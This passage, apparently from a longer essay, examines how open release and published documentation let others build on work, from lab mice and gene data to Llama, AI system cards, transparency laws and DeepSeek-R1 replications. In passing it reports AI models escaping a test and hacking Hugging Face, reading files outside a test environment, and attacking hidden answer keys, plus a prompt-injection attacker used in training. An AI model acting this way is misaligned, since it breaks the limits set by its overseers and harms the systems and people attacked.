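| Senior authors who had not cited the mouse before | +38% |
| Senior authors who had cited it before | +13% (not statistically significant) |
| Institutions that had not cited the mouse before | +27% |
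| Institutions that had cited it before | +13% |

Anyone could already read the papers describing these mice, so the increase is a fair measure of what cheap access to the animal adds to a written description. Most of the new work came from people who had not used the mouse before. The later papers also covered more varied subjects, with many more keywords that had never appeared in earlier work on the same mouse.

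The estimate for Cre-lox mice alone was 47%, but it was based on only 28 mice. Some researchers may also have switched from mice in the comparison group to the newly accessible ones, which would exaggerate the effect. But before the agreements, the covered mice and the main comparison group had similar citation patterns.

The published version, *Of Mice and Academics* (Aghion, Murray and colleagues, 2016), adds that scientists did not create fewer new engineered mice after the agreements. This is only weak evidence about AI companies' incentives, because an academic whose mouse becomes popular gains citations and perhaps a promotion, while a company that gives away its model may lose paying customers.

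### Cell lines in a public library

The American Type Culture Collection stores cells and microorganisms, checks their identity and sends them to researchers. Scientists tend to deposit their most important materials, so simply comparing these with other materials would overstate the effect of depositing them on follow-on research. Furman and Stern (2010), in *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, therefore studied three collections that moved there for reasons unrelated to their importance. Two came from institutions with funding problems, and the third moved because the scientist in charge of it changed jobs.

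Furman and Stern matched 108 papers describing the transferred materials to 108 similar papers. Citations to the first group rose by 57 to 135% after the transfer, depending on the method. Allowing the two groups to follow different trends as the papers aged reduced the main estimate from 125% to 68%. The number of institutions citing a paper for the first time rose by 98%. Citations to other papers by the same authors also rose, so researchers had probably not just switched from one of the authors' materials to another.

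Researchers could already request these cells from the laboratories that kept them, and no patents prevented this. The library added reliability and convenience. Reliability mattered because a vigorous cancer cell line called HeLa had contaminated dozens of other lines, and scientists had unknowingly studied the wrong cells for years. MIT News' *How research goes viral* reports that citations rose by 116% for papers in lesser-known journals and by 70% for those in leading ones, perhaps because readers had more doubts about the former.

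Weight files need this service less, because anyone can calculate a short fingerprint of a file and check that it matches the original. Part of the effect on cell lines would therefore not carry over. Websites such as Hugging Face do, however, offer the convenience of permanent storage and standard formats.

It cost at most about $10,000 to deposit a material. Furman and Stern estimate that a deposit would bring even an ordinary biology paper about 9.7 extra citations in five years, or roughly $1,000 per citation, compared with $2,900 for funding new research. Citations are a crude measure, but the comparison suggests that making existing work usable can be good value for money.

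### Genes that everyone could look at

In the 1990s the public Human Genome Project began posting new DNA sequences online within 24 hours. A private company, Celera, sequenced the genome in parallel and stopped in 2001. Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, studied 1,682 genes that Celera had sequenced by then but the public project had not. Anyone could look at Celera's data after agreeing not to redistribute or commercialise it, and academics could use it for non-commercial research. Companies had to negotiate a licence before selling anything based on it. Drug companies knew the public project would reach the same genes by 2003, but they paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access because, according to Craig Venter, who led Celera, they "didn't want to wait for it".

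By 2009 the average Celera gene had 1.2 papers about it, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in 2001. Laboratories used 3% of Celera genes in diagnostic tests, compared with 5.4% of the others. Part of this gap arose because the public project had prioritized genes of known medical importance, such as the one for Huntington's disease, and not because of Celera's terms. Williams therefore also followed each gene before and after it became public, and compared Celera genes that became public in 2002 with those that became public in 2003.

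Williams concludes that Celera's terms reduced follow-on research and products by about 20 to 30%, although the before-and-after comparison gave an estimate of 45% for papers. The genes that became public in 2003 never clearly caught up with the 2002 group. Papers on the two groups soon appeared equally often, but several years later scientists still knew less about what the 2003 genes did.

These results suggest that a licence can reduce follow-on work even when everyone can see the material. Open-weight licences that restrict commercial use might have a similar effect. They would mainly deter companies with lawyers, which are also among the most likely to turn a model into a useful product. People who want to misuse a model would probably ignore the licence.

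Williams does not claim that the world would have been better off without Celera. Many observers think its arrival sped up the public project, and Celera might never have started if it had expected to give its data away.

Gene patents seem to have been less of an obstacle. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, compared genes in successful and unsuccessful patent applications and found no important effect on follow-on research or commercial investment. Patented genes had attracted more interest even before they were patented, so simply comparing them with unpatented genes would have made patents look helpful. The difference from Celera may be that scientists can read a patent without signing anything, whereas Celera's users and DuPont's academic users had to accept conditions before they could start. If so, the difficulty of getting access matters more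 than whether somebody owns the material.

A software example would be closer to weights. Trlifaj mentions Kim, Fontana and Greenstein (2024), who used some of the FCC's records to study how open-source drivers affected the supply chains of Wi-Fi routers. A driver is a program that lets a computer control a piece of hardware. As with a weight file, a follower can modify an open-source driver without writing one from scratch.

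### Why newcomers arrive

Suppose an unusual mouse experiment costs 20 and has a 25% chance of producing a result worth 100. A laboratory that already has the mouse can expect to gain 5, so it goes ahead. A newcomer that must first spend 30 to license or create the mouse can expect to lose 25. The newcomer might still run a safe experiment that costs 20 and has a 90% chance of a result worth 60, because the expected gain is 54 − 20 − 30 = 4. High access costs therefore keep out many newcomers and push the rest towards safe projects. If the mouse costs 1, the unusual experiment is worthwhile for the newcomer too.

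The established laboratory could also run the unusual experiment, but it may never think of it. In the late 1960s scientists found a heat-loving bacterium in the hot springs of Yellowstone National Park and deposited it in the American Type Culture Collection, with no practical use in mind. More than 15 years later Kary Mullis, a researcher at a private company, used it to develop a way of copying DNA that is now standard in laboratories. An originator that chooses who can build on its work, by negotiating each licence separately, would probably miss many uses like this.

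An AI model that others build on can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and almost nothing to download. However, a large model still needs expensive hardware to run, so newcomers are more likely to work with small models or rent computers by the hour.

### Fine-tuning a released model

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. A hospital might collect 10,000 questions from nurses, with good answers. The software feeds each question to the model and checks the probability *p* that the model gave to each token of the good answer. The error for a token is −ln *p*, so it falls from 1.61 to 0.69 if *p* rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The software then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the average error and repeats the process with the next batch of examples.

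Pretraining works in almost the same way but needs far more text. The computing required is roughly proportional to the number of weights in use times the number of tokens. If the hospital's examples average 1,000 tokens and the model goes through them three times, fine-tuning uses 30 million tokens. The smallest K2-Horizon model used 5.03 trillion in pretraining, about 170,000 times as many. Fine-tuning that model on the hospital's examples would therefore take less than a thousandth of 1% of the computing used to pretrain it.

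Low-rank adaptation, a popular shortcut, also reduces the memory needed. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has about 16.8 million numbers. The correction is the product of two thin grids, which could be 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096. Together these have 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. The computer still has to hold the whole model in memory, so most people still can't fine-tune a model as large as Kimi K3.

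Besides computing, adapting a released model requires someone to write or collect good examples and check that the model hasn't become worse at other things. In a survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 18% of developers named fine-tuning or customisation as a difficulty, and 27% named the cost of computing or other infrastructure. These figures come from Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which argues in favour of open models.

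### Llama, from leak to open release

OpenAI released the weights of its earliest language models but kept those of GPT-3 and most later models secret. On 24 February 2023, Meta published the code and training details for its model Llama, but researchers and officials had to apply for the weights. Somebody leaked the weights to the public on 3 March. Meta tried to have the copies taken down, but on 18 July it made the weights of Llama 2 openly downloadable.

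Developers soon produced many variants of Llama. According to Meta, people had downloaded Llama models nearly 350 million times by 2024. The French company Mistral and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek released open-weight models of their own, and Google and OpenAI later did too.

The leak shows how fragile restricted access to a weight file can be, since one person with a copy could make it available worldwide. The amount of follow-on work the leak caused is harder to determine. OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month, when interest in language models was already growing quickly, so developers might have built more language model projects even without the leak.

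By July 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models, according to Özcan and colleagues. The code-sharing site GitHub counted nearly 150,000 open projects using generative AI in 2024, 98% more than the year before. Both totals include original work as well as derivatives, so they only roughly indicate how much people build on released weights.

In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, were open-weight, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. If developers adapt the models they already use, many new derivatives now start from Chinese weights. This is weak evidence, though, because a company can use a model heavily without changing it, and OpenRouter handles only part of the world's traffic.

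Özcan and colleagues also noted that few studies had examined the economic effects of open-weight models. A study like the one on mice would compare research on a model before and after its release with research on similar models that stayed closed. It would be most convincing if the release date were unrelated to how promising the model was, so a leak might be more useful to economists than a planned release.

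### Bond yields around model releases

Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, looked for the effects of model releases in financial markets. Long-term interest rates depend partly on what people expect. Someone who expects to be much richer in 20 years, or a catastrophe before then, has less reason to save, so borrowers have to pay more interest.

Björkegren examined US bond yields over the 15 trading days before and after each of 47 model releases. Long-term government yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release and rose by about the same amount around the typical open one. Corporate yields moved similarly. The difference between open and closed releases did not seem to depend on how good the models were or whether the developers were Chinese.

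One interpretation is that investors expect open models to spread the gains from AI more widely and raise growth. Another is that companies borrow more when they can run models on their own computers. Björkegren leaves both possibilities open and also considers that the release dates may have coincided with other market news.

That last possibility is serious because the windows overlap. The 47 windows total 1,457 trading days, but the sample covers at most about three years, or 750 trading days, so the average day falls into about two windows. For example, OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss and its closed model GPT-5 in the same week. Björkegren's main method tries to separate the effects of overlapping releases by assuming that those effects add up. The rise around open releases is also less certain than the difference between open and closed releases, because in some tests the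 rise was hard to distinguish from the general trend.

Even a firm result would only show what investors expected, and government bonds are very indirect evidence of who builds on a model. The share prices of competing developers would be more informative, because they should fall if investors think those companies will lose customers to an open release. Björkegren found some signs of lower returns for American technology companies around open releases, but the data were too noisy to support a conclusion.

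### Small variations and the next model

Sceptics can reasonably object that most derivative models are trivial. Anyone can upload a compressed copy of a released model in an afternoon, and a website may count it as a new model. The total number of derivatives is therefore a poor measure of innovation. A more useful count would include only derivatives that handle a new language or task, or that come from developers who had not published before, much as Murray and colleagues counted new keywords and new authors.

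But releasing the weights can still be useful even if many of the derivatives are unimportant. No papers were published between 2001 and 2009 about most of the genes in Williams's data, but that doesn't mean sequencing them was pointless. A variation also takes few resources to make, so it can be worth making for a small group of people. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. A large developer has little reason to take on such a project, but a local group might manage it if it can start from someone else's weights.

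It is less clear that weights help a follower build the next frontier model, though they do help in some ways. A follower can continue training where the originator stopped, as Moonshot itself did in turning K3 into K3.1 Pro. The follower can also use the model to write training text for another, without paying the originator or asking permission.

Building a model with more weights or a different architecture usually requires new pretraining, which takes knowledge that the released file doesn't contain. None of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla reviewed included full information about the training data. A follower without its own pretraining team can adapt each new release, and may beat the originator at a particular task, but has to wait for someone else to release the next model to build on.

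Some releases include the data and training code as well as the weights. Mozilla mentions one such model, from a public consortium in Switzerland. Researchers could compare what other developers did with that release and with a weights-only release of similar quality. If only the full release led to new pretrained models, that would be good evidence that developers need the data and code as well as the weights.

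## What AI developers publish and what the law requires

The developers of the strongest closed models publish neither weights nor training code, so a follower learning from them has to start with the documents they publish. How much those documents reveal depends on what each company chooses to write and, increasingly, on what the law requires.

### Two system cards

OpenAI and Anthropic each released a major model in the first days of September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the most capable model it had made widely available at the time. Anthropic's card covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have the same weights but different safeguards. Newer models have followed, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists addenda to the Astra card for some of them.

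| Contents | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Help in building a comparable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | Hacking, deception, resistance to manipulation, health advice | Weapons knowledge, hacking, misbehaviour, coding, science | Shows what is possible and sets targets |
| Safeguards | Monitoring whenever the model uses tools; user approval for risky actions | Filters on biology and hacking; vetting of Mythos users | Little, though it helps in making a model safe to sell |
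| Incidents | OpenAI models' attack on Hugging Face | A model reading files outside its test environment | Warns of failures to look out for |
| Training methods and data | Reinforcement learning on "diverse datasets" | Web pages, public and private datasets, text written by other models | Confirms approaches that rivals already use |
| Computing | No figure in the training section | No figure in the training section | None |

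Both training sections are short. OpenAI says it filtered Astra's data, partly to reduce personal information, and used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason before answering. Anthropic adds that it removes duplicates, runs its own web crawler and uses data collected up to June 2026. Neither section gives the number of weights or training tokens. Anthropic's card has about 210 pages, with 49 on alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends), 40 on capabilities, 27 on the model's possible welfare and less than one on training data and process. Another seven pages cover a review of the training for signs of cheating, from which a careful rival might learn something about the tasks Anthropic trains on.

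OpenAI is much more forthcoming about how it measures performance. On HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers, longer answers tend to score better, so OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra scored 68.2 before the deduction, with answers averaging 3,185 characters. The deduction is 1,185 / 500 × 1.47 = 3.5 points, which gives the published score of 64.7. Any developer could apply the same correction to its own model.

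Some of the safety tests would be nearly as easy to copy. After its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI took the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym and hid a second copy of each answer in the surrounding test system, where the model had no permission to look. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, made a serious attack on the hiding place in 55.4% of attempts, while Astra never did. A competitor can build a similar test from this description, but would have to choose its own hiding places.

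Outside its training section, the card also contains hints about training. OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker, GPT-Red, which tries to insert malicious instructions into the material the model reads. In the company's own tests, the share of attacks that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. A follower learns that the approach works, but not how OpenAI trained the attacker or how many attacks it took. Similarly, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 matches or beats Fable 5 on coding benchmarks at about half the cost per task. This could encourage a rival to look for the same saving, but it gives no indication of how to achieve it.

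### Scores for openness

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. Companies were least open about training data, computing, and the use and effects of their models after release.

Part of the fall comes from changes in the index. Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the questions and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Without these three companies, the 2025 average would have been 45 or 46, so adding them accounts for less than a third of the fall. In 2024 every company scored had submitted a report for the index, but in 2025 the researchers had to gather the information on six companies themselves. A company that publishes nothing new for the index will tend to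 score worse.

Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, even though it was still one of the three highest scorers. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14. The new questions might explain part of these drops, but Amazon, Anthropic and Google faced the same questions and lost only 2 to 6 points each.

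DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba release model weights but averaged 30 on the index, below the overall average. IBM and AI21 Labs, which also release weights, averaged 81. A developer can therefore let anyone download and modify a model while saying very little about how it was made. The average of 30 may reflect more than secrecy about methods, because the index also covers usage policies and economic impact, and a company has trouble tracking the use of a model that runs on other people's computers. But the low score is consistent with Islam and Zaman's audit, in which open-weight releases met few of the criteria on pretraining.

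The choice of questions can greatly change a developer's ranking. xAI came joint last in the index with 14 points, while *AI Transparency Atlas* put it among the best, at around 80%. The *Atlas* gives 45% of its marks for safety tests and dangerous capabilities and 5% for hardware, software and energy use, whereas 34 of the index's 100 questions are about the data, computing and other resources behind the model. The *Atlas* also uses language models to do the marking. A developer can therefore be fairly open about risks while disclosing little about its methods, and the two September cards appear to fit this pattern.

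Smaller developers, by contrast, often disclose more about their models' design than about safety testing. The *Atlas* examined 100 model cards from Hugging Face and found that more than 90% described the model's architecture, but only about 65% mentioned safety evaluation. These developers probably have less to lose from explaining their methods, and less money to spend on testing.

### The laws in California, New York and the European Union

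California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, in September 2025. AGORA, a database of AI laws, has the enacted text under the title *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows SB 53 closely, often word for word. The State Senate's codified version (2026) gives its effective date as 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American think tank AEI. In Europe, the main texts are the EU AI Act of 2024 and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 2025, which companies can voluntarily sign to show how they meet the Act's requirements.

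| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only if revenue exceeds $500 million | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market; the Act presumes "systemic risk", with extra duties, above 10²⁵ operations |
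| What the public gets | A safety framework, and a report on each new model with summaries of its risk assessments | The same | A summary of the content used for training |
| What only regulators get | Quarterly summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use; critical safety incidents within 15 days | The same, but incidents within 72 hours | Technical documentation, on request; reports of serious incidents |
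| What developers may withhold | Details whose removal is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law | The same | Trade secrets, when informing companies that build on the model; regulators must keep the documentation confidential |
| Must they publish weights? | No | No | No |

An operation here is a single addition or multiplication. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each weight in use, so a model like Kimi K3, with 104 billion weights in use, would need about 160 trillion tokens of pretraining to reach California's threshold. Motif 3's developers used 12.5 trillion. Later rounds of training also count, so a company could reach the threshold with fewer than 160 trillion pretraining tokens, but a strong model from an efficient developer could easily stay below it. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is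 a tenth of California's, or about 16 trillion tokens for a model like Kimi K3, and the EU's other duties have no such threshold.

A developer below the American threshold can read its larger competitors' disclosures without publishing anything in return, like the uncovered company in the earlier example that made a profit of 90. How much it benefits depends on what those competitors must disclose. For each new model, California and New York require the developer to publish its website and a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output, and the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments (for instance, of whether the model could help cause more than 50 deaths), the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can satisfy all of these requirements, and a rival could not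 learn how to train the model from the required information.

Both laws mention weights mainly as something to protect. A large developer must explain in its framework how it keeps unreleased weights safe from theft or tampering, and must report unauthorised access to weights if it results in death or injury.

The original California bill was more demanding. According to a committee analysis by California Assembly staff, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have begun in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Without these audits, readers largely have to trust the developer's account of what it found. Both state laws ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith.

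The EU requires developers to disclose far more about their methods, but mostly in confidence. A developer must document the model's architecture and number of weights, the training techniques and main design choices, the origin and selection of the data, and the computing and energy used. It must give this documentation to the European Commission's AI Office or a national authority on request. Fetter and colleagues described a similar arrangement for fracking recipes. A developer must also give companies that build on its model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits.

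The public summary of training content is the EU requirement most likely to help a follower. It must cover the main data collections, but the Act's introductory text says it should be broad in scope rather than technically detailed, and should take trade secrets into account. A rival might learn that a developer used a particular archive, but would still have to work out how much of it to use, in what order, and which parts to discard.

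Under EU law, developers of freely licensed open models don't have to prepare the technical documentation if they publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. Models that pose systemic risk are not exempt. The exemption encourages companies to release weights, but it also lets them document less about their methods. They still have to publish the summary of training content.

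Signatories to the code's safety chapter also send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model with systemic risk. They publish summaries only as far as needed to assess or reduce those risks, and may remove commercially sensitive information or details that would weaken a safeguard.

The penalties for not complying also differ. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is little compared with the cost of developing a leading model. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026. New York's regulator can, however, consider requiring more publication without new legislation, so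 the duties there may grow.

China, by contrast, is considering how to stop technology from leaving the country. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. Technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases would be exempt. This exemption is realistic because a government can't do much to restrict a paper or a weight file once people abroad have copies. But if Chinese developers keep publishing, the exemption also means the controls may do little to slow followers elsewhere.

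### Compliance and redaction

Anthropic uses one compliance framework for California's law and the EU code, so customers and competitors everywhere can read a document it wrote partly to satisfy California. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Bateman and colleagues argue that how California carries out its law will affect AI governance in other countries.

California's law also requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, which makes voluntary promises legally binding. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking such a promise by not publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control over a model (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). This is an accusation, not a court's finding. If such complaints succeed, developers will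 have a reason to promise less in their frameworks, much as companies that feared disclosure reworded their patents to reveal less.

California's law did not cover the incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, says this was a mistake. The law probably did not apply because its definition of a critical safety incident requires an injury or death, a catastrophe such as a billion dollars of damage, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. New York's law has the same definition, so its shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours would not have helped.

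OpenAI voluntarily published a technical report on the attack. In August 2026 it also asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A company whose incident is already in the news loses little by disclosing the details, and a stricter law would make its competitors disclose theirs. Incident reports under the law would go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, not to the public. Starting in 2027, the office will publish only anonymous totals once a year, so other developers could learn less from those totals than from OpenAI's report.

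It is hard to measure how much developers redact. Anthropic published its August 2026 risk report with redactions and linked to it from the Fable 5.1 card. Under the state laws, a developer that redacts a required document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. It must also keep the full version for five years. A researcher could eventually count these descriptions, as Trlifaj counted the growing number of confidentiality claims in wireless filings.

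But such a count would miss most of the secrecy. The FCC demanded circuit schematics, so a company that wanted to hide them had to ask. California and New York do not require developers to disclose training methods, so developers can leave them out without redacting anything. Developers can also report a test and withhold the result. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, complained that Google's short overview of its tests for Gemini 3 Pro often did this, and that even Anthropic's 150-page card for Opus 4.5 did so several times.

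Developers can also change a document after release. In the three and a half weeks after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI corrected its health scores, removed a comparison chart and added warnings about what its alignment tests could prove. It listed these changes at the top of the card. Correcting errors is better than leaving them in place, but customers who read the card on release day saw the uncorrected health scores.

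### The argument over trade secrets

Developers can object that publishing their methods, which are mostly unpatented, would help competitors copy them. *AI Transparency Atlas* notes that detailed documentation may reveal advantages in training methods, data or architecture, and that it takes time away from product work. Disclosure can also weaken safety measures, since a full description of a filter for dangerous requests would help people get around it. This may be why the state laws list public safety and cybersecurity separately from trade secrets.

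Advocates of transparency reply that outsiders can't judge a developer's claims without more information. If a benchmark's questions were in the training data, the model may have memorised the answers. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed this overlap, and that companies often gave too little detail for anyone to repeat their tests. They consider transparency necessary for competition and for limiting harm to society, but for many of the topics they covered, they do not expect market forces to improve it.

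IBM scored 95 in the index, including points on six questions that no other company answered adequately, so a company can disclose nearly everything Wan and colleagues ask about. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may value such documentation when they choose a supplier, and it isn't competing to build the most capable model, so we can't infer much from its example about what OpenAI or Anthropic would lose by disclosing as much.

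Much of the disagreement disappears if we look at one item at a time. A developer could publish the share of each benchmark's questions that appeared in its training data, which would help customers interpret the scores, and competitors would learn almost nothing from it. Total computing is a harder case, because a rival could use it to estimate roughly how much a similar model would cost, though not to learn how to train one. A full data mixture or reinforcement learning recipe could save a rival months of experiments. The trade secret argument is strongest for these recipes, but neither American law requires developers to publish them, and the EU lets developers share them with the regulator without making them public.

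## Case histories of AI methods being copied

How much time a published method saves a rival depends on what else the rival lacks. OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020 but did not release the weights, and other companies spent the next two years building similar models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and revealed little about its training. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, along with its weights and a paper on the method.

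### GPT-3 and the models that followed

Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022) examines GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, and eight similar models. Cottier consulted about 30 experts and estimated what the developers had spent and what they had learned from one another.

DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months of GPT-3's publication but did not announce it until December 2021. The first successful replication of GPT-3 was Meta's OPT-175B, released in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3. Its accuracy was about 2% lower than GPT-3's on average across 14 benchmarks, and Cottier counted the two models as equally good. EleutherAI, an independent research group, also tried to replicate GPT-3 but only reached 20 billion weights.

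Neither of these lags measures how long copying takes. Geoffrey Irving, who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, recalled that the Gopher team began scaling language models soon after he arrived, months before the GPT-3 paper, though the paper gave the work an extra push. Meta's project took only about 11 weeks, so most of the 23 months passed before it started.

Waiting also made copying GPT-3 much cheaper. Cottier estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost OpenAI $12 million in computing, and that trial runs and experiments brought the total to $49 million. For Meta, he estimates $1.7 million for the final run and $6 million in total. Meta's newer chips were up to six times as efficient, and by then developers could find more advice and free software for large training runs. A company in no hurry probably saved more by waiting two years than any document could have saved it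 in 2020.

Computing power was the main barrier, followed by skill. In the average project, computing cost about 16 times as much as salaries, although Cottier's range is 3 to 81 times. Skill mattered partly because less skilled teams wasted more computing power. Cottier estimates that a developer with about $10 million to spend on computing could replicate GPT-3 with about four people who had a combined two years' experience of training large models. A developer with only $2 million could afford very few failed runs, and only three to seven laboratories had the staff and hardware to succeed on that budget. Much of this skill is tacit knowledge, so a follower that doesn't hire people who have it must pay for more mistakes.

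All the developers in the study published their model's architecture, training process and hyperparameters (settings such as how much each training step may change the weights). They released code, data and weights much less often. Cottier concludes that the published training details did more to spread GPT-3-like models than the released code, data and weights did. The table gives his estimates for particular items, with 90% ranges in brackets.

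| Item | Estimated effect on followers |
|---|---|
| Hyperparameters, which developers published | Saved 8% of the computing cost of a replication (1 to 20%), and shortened EleutherAI's project by one month (0 to 3 months) |
| Training code, which was not available | Delayed EleutherAI by two months (1 to 6 months) and Meta by two weeks (1 to 6 weeks) |
| Large datasets and the code to process them, which were not available | Delayed EleutherAI by four weeks (1 to 10 weeks) |

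Judging by these figures, the conclusion does not seem to hold for EleutherAI, which lost more time to the missing code than it saved by using the published settings. It makes more sense for followers as a whole, because everyone could use the published details, while developers released code and weights late or not at all. A company like Meta could also write its own code within weeks. The ranking therefore depends on what developers chose to release. If a law had made OpenAI publish its training code in May 2020, the code might have mattered more than the settings.

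Google and DeepMind hardly needed the published details of GPT-3's training. They already had the engineers, data and chips, and in Cottier's view they mainly lacked the insight that a model like GPT-3 was worth building and that larger models would be predictably better. GPT-3's results gave them that insight. The finer details mostly helped developers behind the leaders, such as Meta and EleutherAI, which knew enough to use them but had not yet worked them out. Cohen and Levinthal's work on absorptive capacity suggested that a training report would help the originator's closest rivals most, but in this case those rivals already knew most of what was in it.

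Cottier thought it 70% likely that the three leading developers of language models, then Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, would publish less in future. He welcomed this because he wanted to slow the spread of powerful AI. The forecast has come true for the strongest closed models. For example, OpenAI disclosed GPT-3's size in 2020 but not GPT-6 Astra's in 2026. Some of their competitors have become more open, and R1 is probably the best-known example.

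### What DeepSeek published about R1

When OpenAI announced o1, it said it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason, and showed that scores rose with more training and more time to think. It did not explain the training in detail, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users. Rivals learned that the approach worked but had to develop their own training methods.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes in detail one way to train a model to reason. DeepSeek started from a pretrained model with 671 billion weights and gave it questions with answers that a computer can check, such as competition maths problems. The model wrote 16 solutions to each question. A program then compared each final answer with the correct one, or ran the model's code against tests. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct solutions and for following the required format, without grading the reasoning itself.

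The training software then scored each solution against the other 15:

score = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose four of the 16 solutions are correct and earn 1, while the rest earn 0, leaving aside the reward for format. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct solution scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The software adjusts the weights to make solutions like the correct ones more likely and those like the wrong ones less likely, but limits how far the model can change at once. If all 16 are correct, or all are wrong, no solution is better than the others and the model learns nothing from the question.

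DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions in each. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also began to write longer solutions and check its own work, although DeepSeek had not given it examples of either.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained the original model on a few thousand readable examples and then used reinforcement learning again. It had the resulting model write solutions to many more problems, kept about 600,000 correct ones, added 200,000 examples of writing and other tasks, and trained on all of these examples. A final round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

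The first version of the DeepSeek-R1 paper, from January 2025, left out many training details. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, a survey published that May (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), noted that DeepSeek had not released its training data or the settings for the main training stages. An expanded version of the paper later added many of the settings and described the training problems, including 26,000 in maths.

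The expanded version also contains know-how that would otherwise have remained unwritten. For example, DeepSeek compared its method with PPO, an older form of reinforcement learning, and found that PPO performed considerably worse when one setting was left at the default used in most open-source software. Changing that setting from 0.95 to 1 almost closed the gap. DeepSeek also used rewards based on human preferences only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final round, because longer training with them might teach the model to exploit the reward instead of giving better answers. Another developer could discover both facts independently, but only after paying for some training runs that gave poor results.

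### Who reproduced R1

Other groups began reproducing parts of R1 within weeks. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (April 2025) lists several attempts. The most ambitious was Open-R1, in which the company Hugging Face set out to reproduce every stage of the training in public. The table gives some of the projects that Zhang and colleagues compared. Qwen is a family of open-weight models from Alibaba.

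| Project | Starting model | What it took from DeepSeek | Training material |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL (Hong Kong University of Science and Technology) | Qwen, 7 billion weights | The method | 8,000 maths problems |
| DAPO (ByteDance) | Qwen, 32 billion | The method | 17,000 maths problems |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero (StepFun) | Qwen, 32 billion | The method | 129,000 problems |
| DeepScaleR (Agentica Project) | A small model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, 1.5 billion | The method and the weights | 40,000 maths problems |
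| s1K-1.1 | Qwen, 32 billion | R1's answers | 1,000 worked solutions |
| Light-R1 | Qwen, 32 billion | R1's answers | About 79,000 worked solutions |

Zhang and colleagues list 15 outside projects that used reinforcement learning, which help separate the effect of DeepSeek's R1 paper from the effect of the model. Four started from a model that DeepSeek had released or that someone had trained on R1's answers. The other 11 started from models unrelated to R1, so their developers could have done the same work if DeepSeek had published the paper but not the weights.

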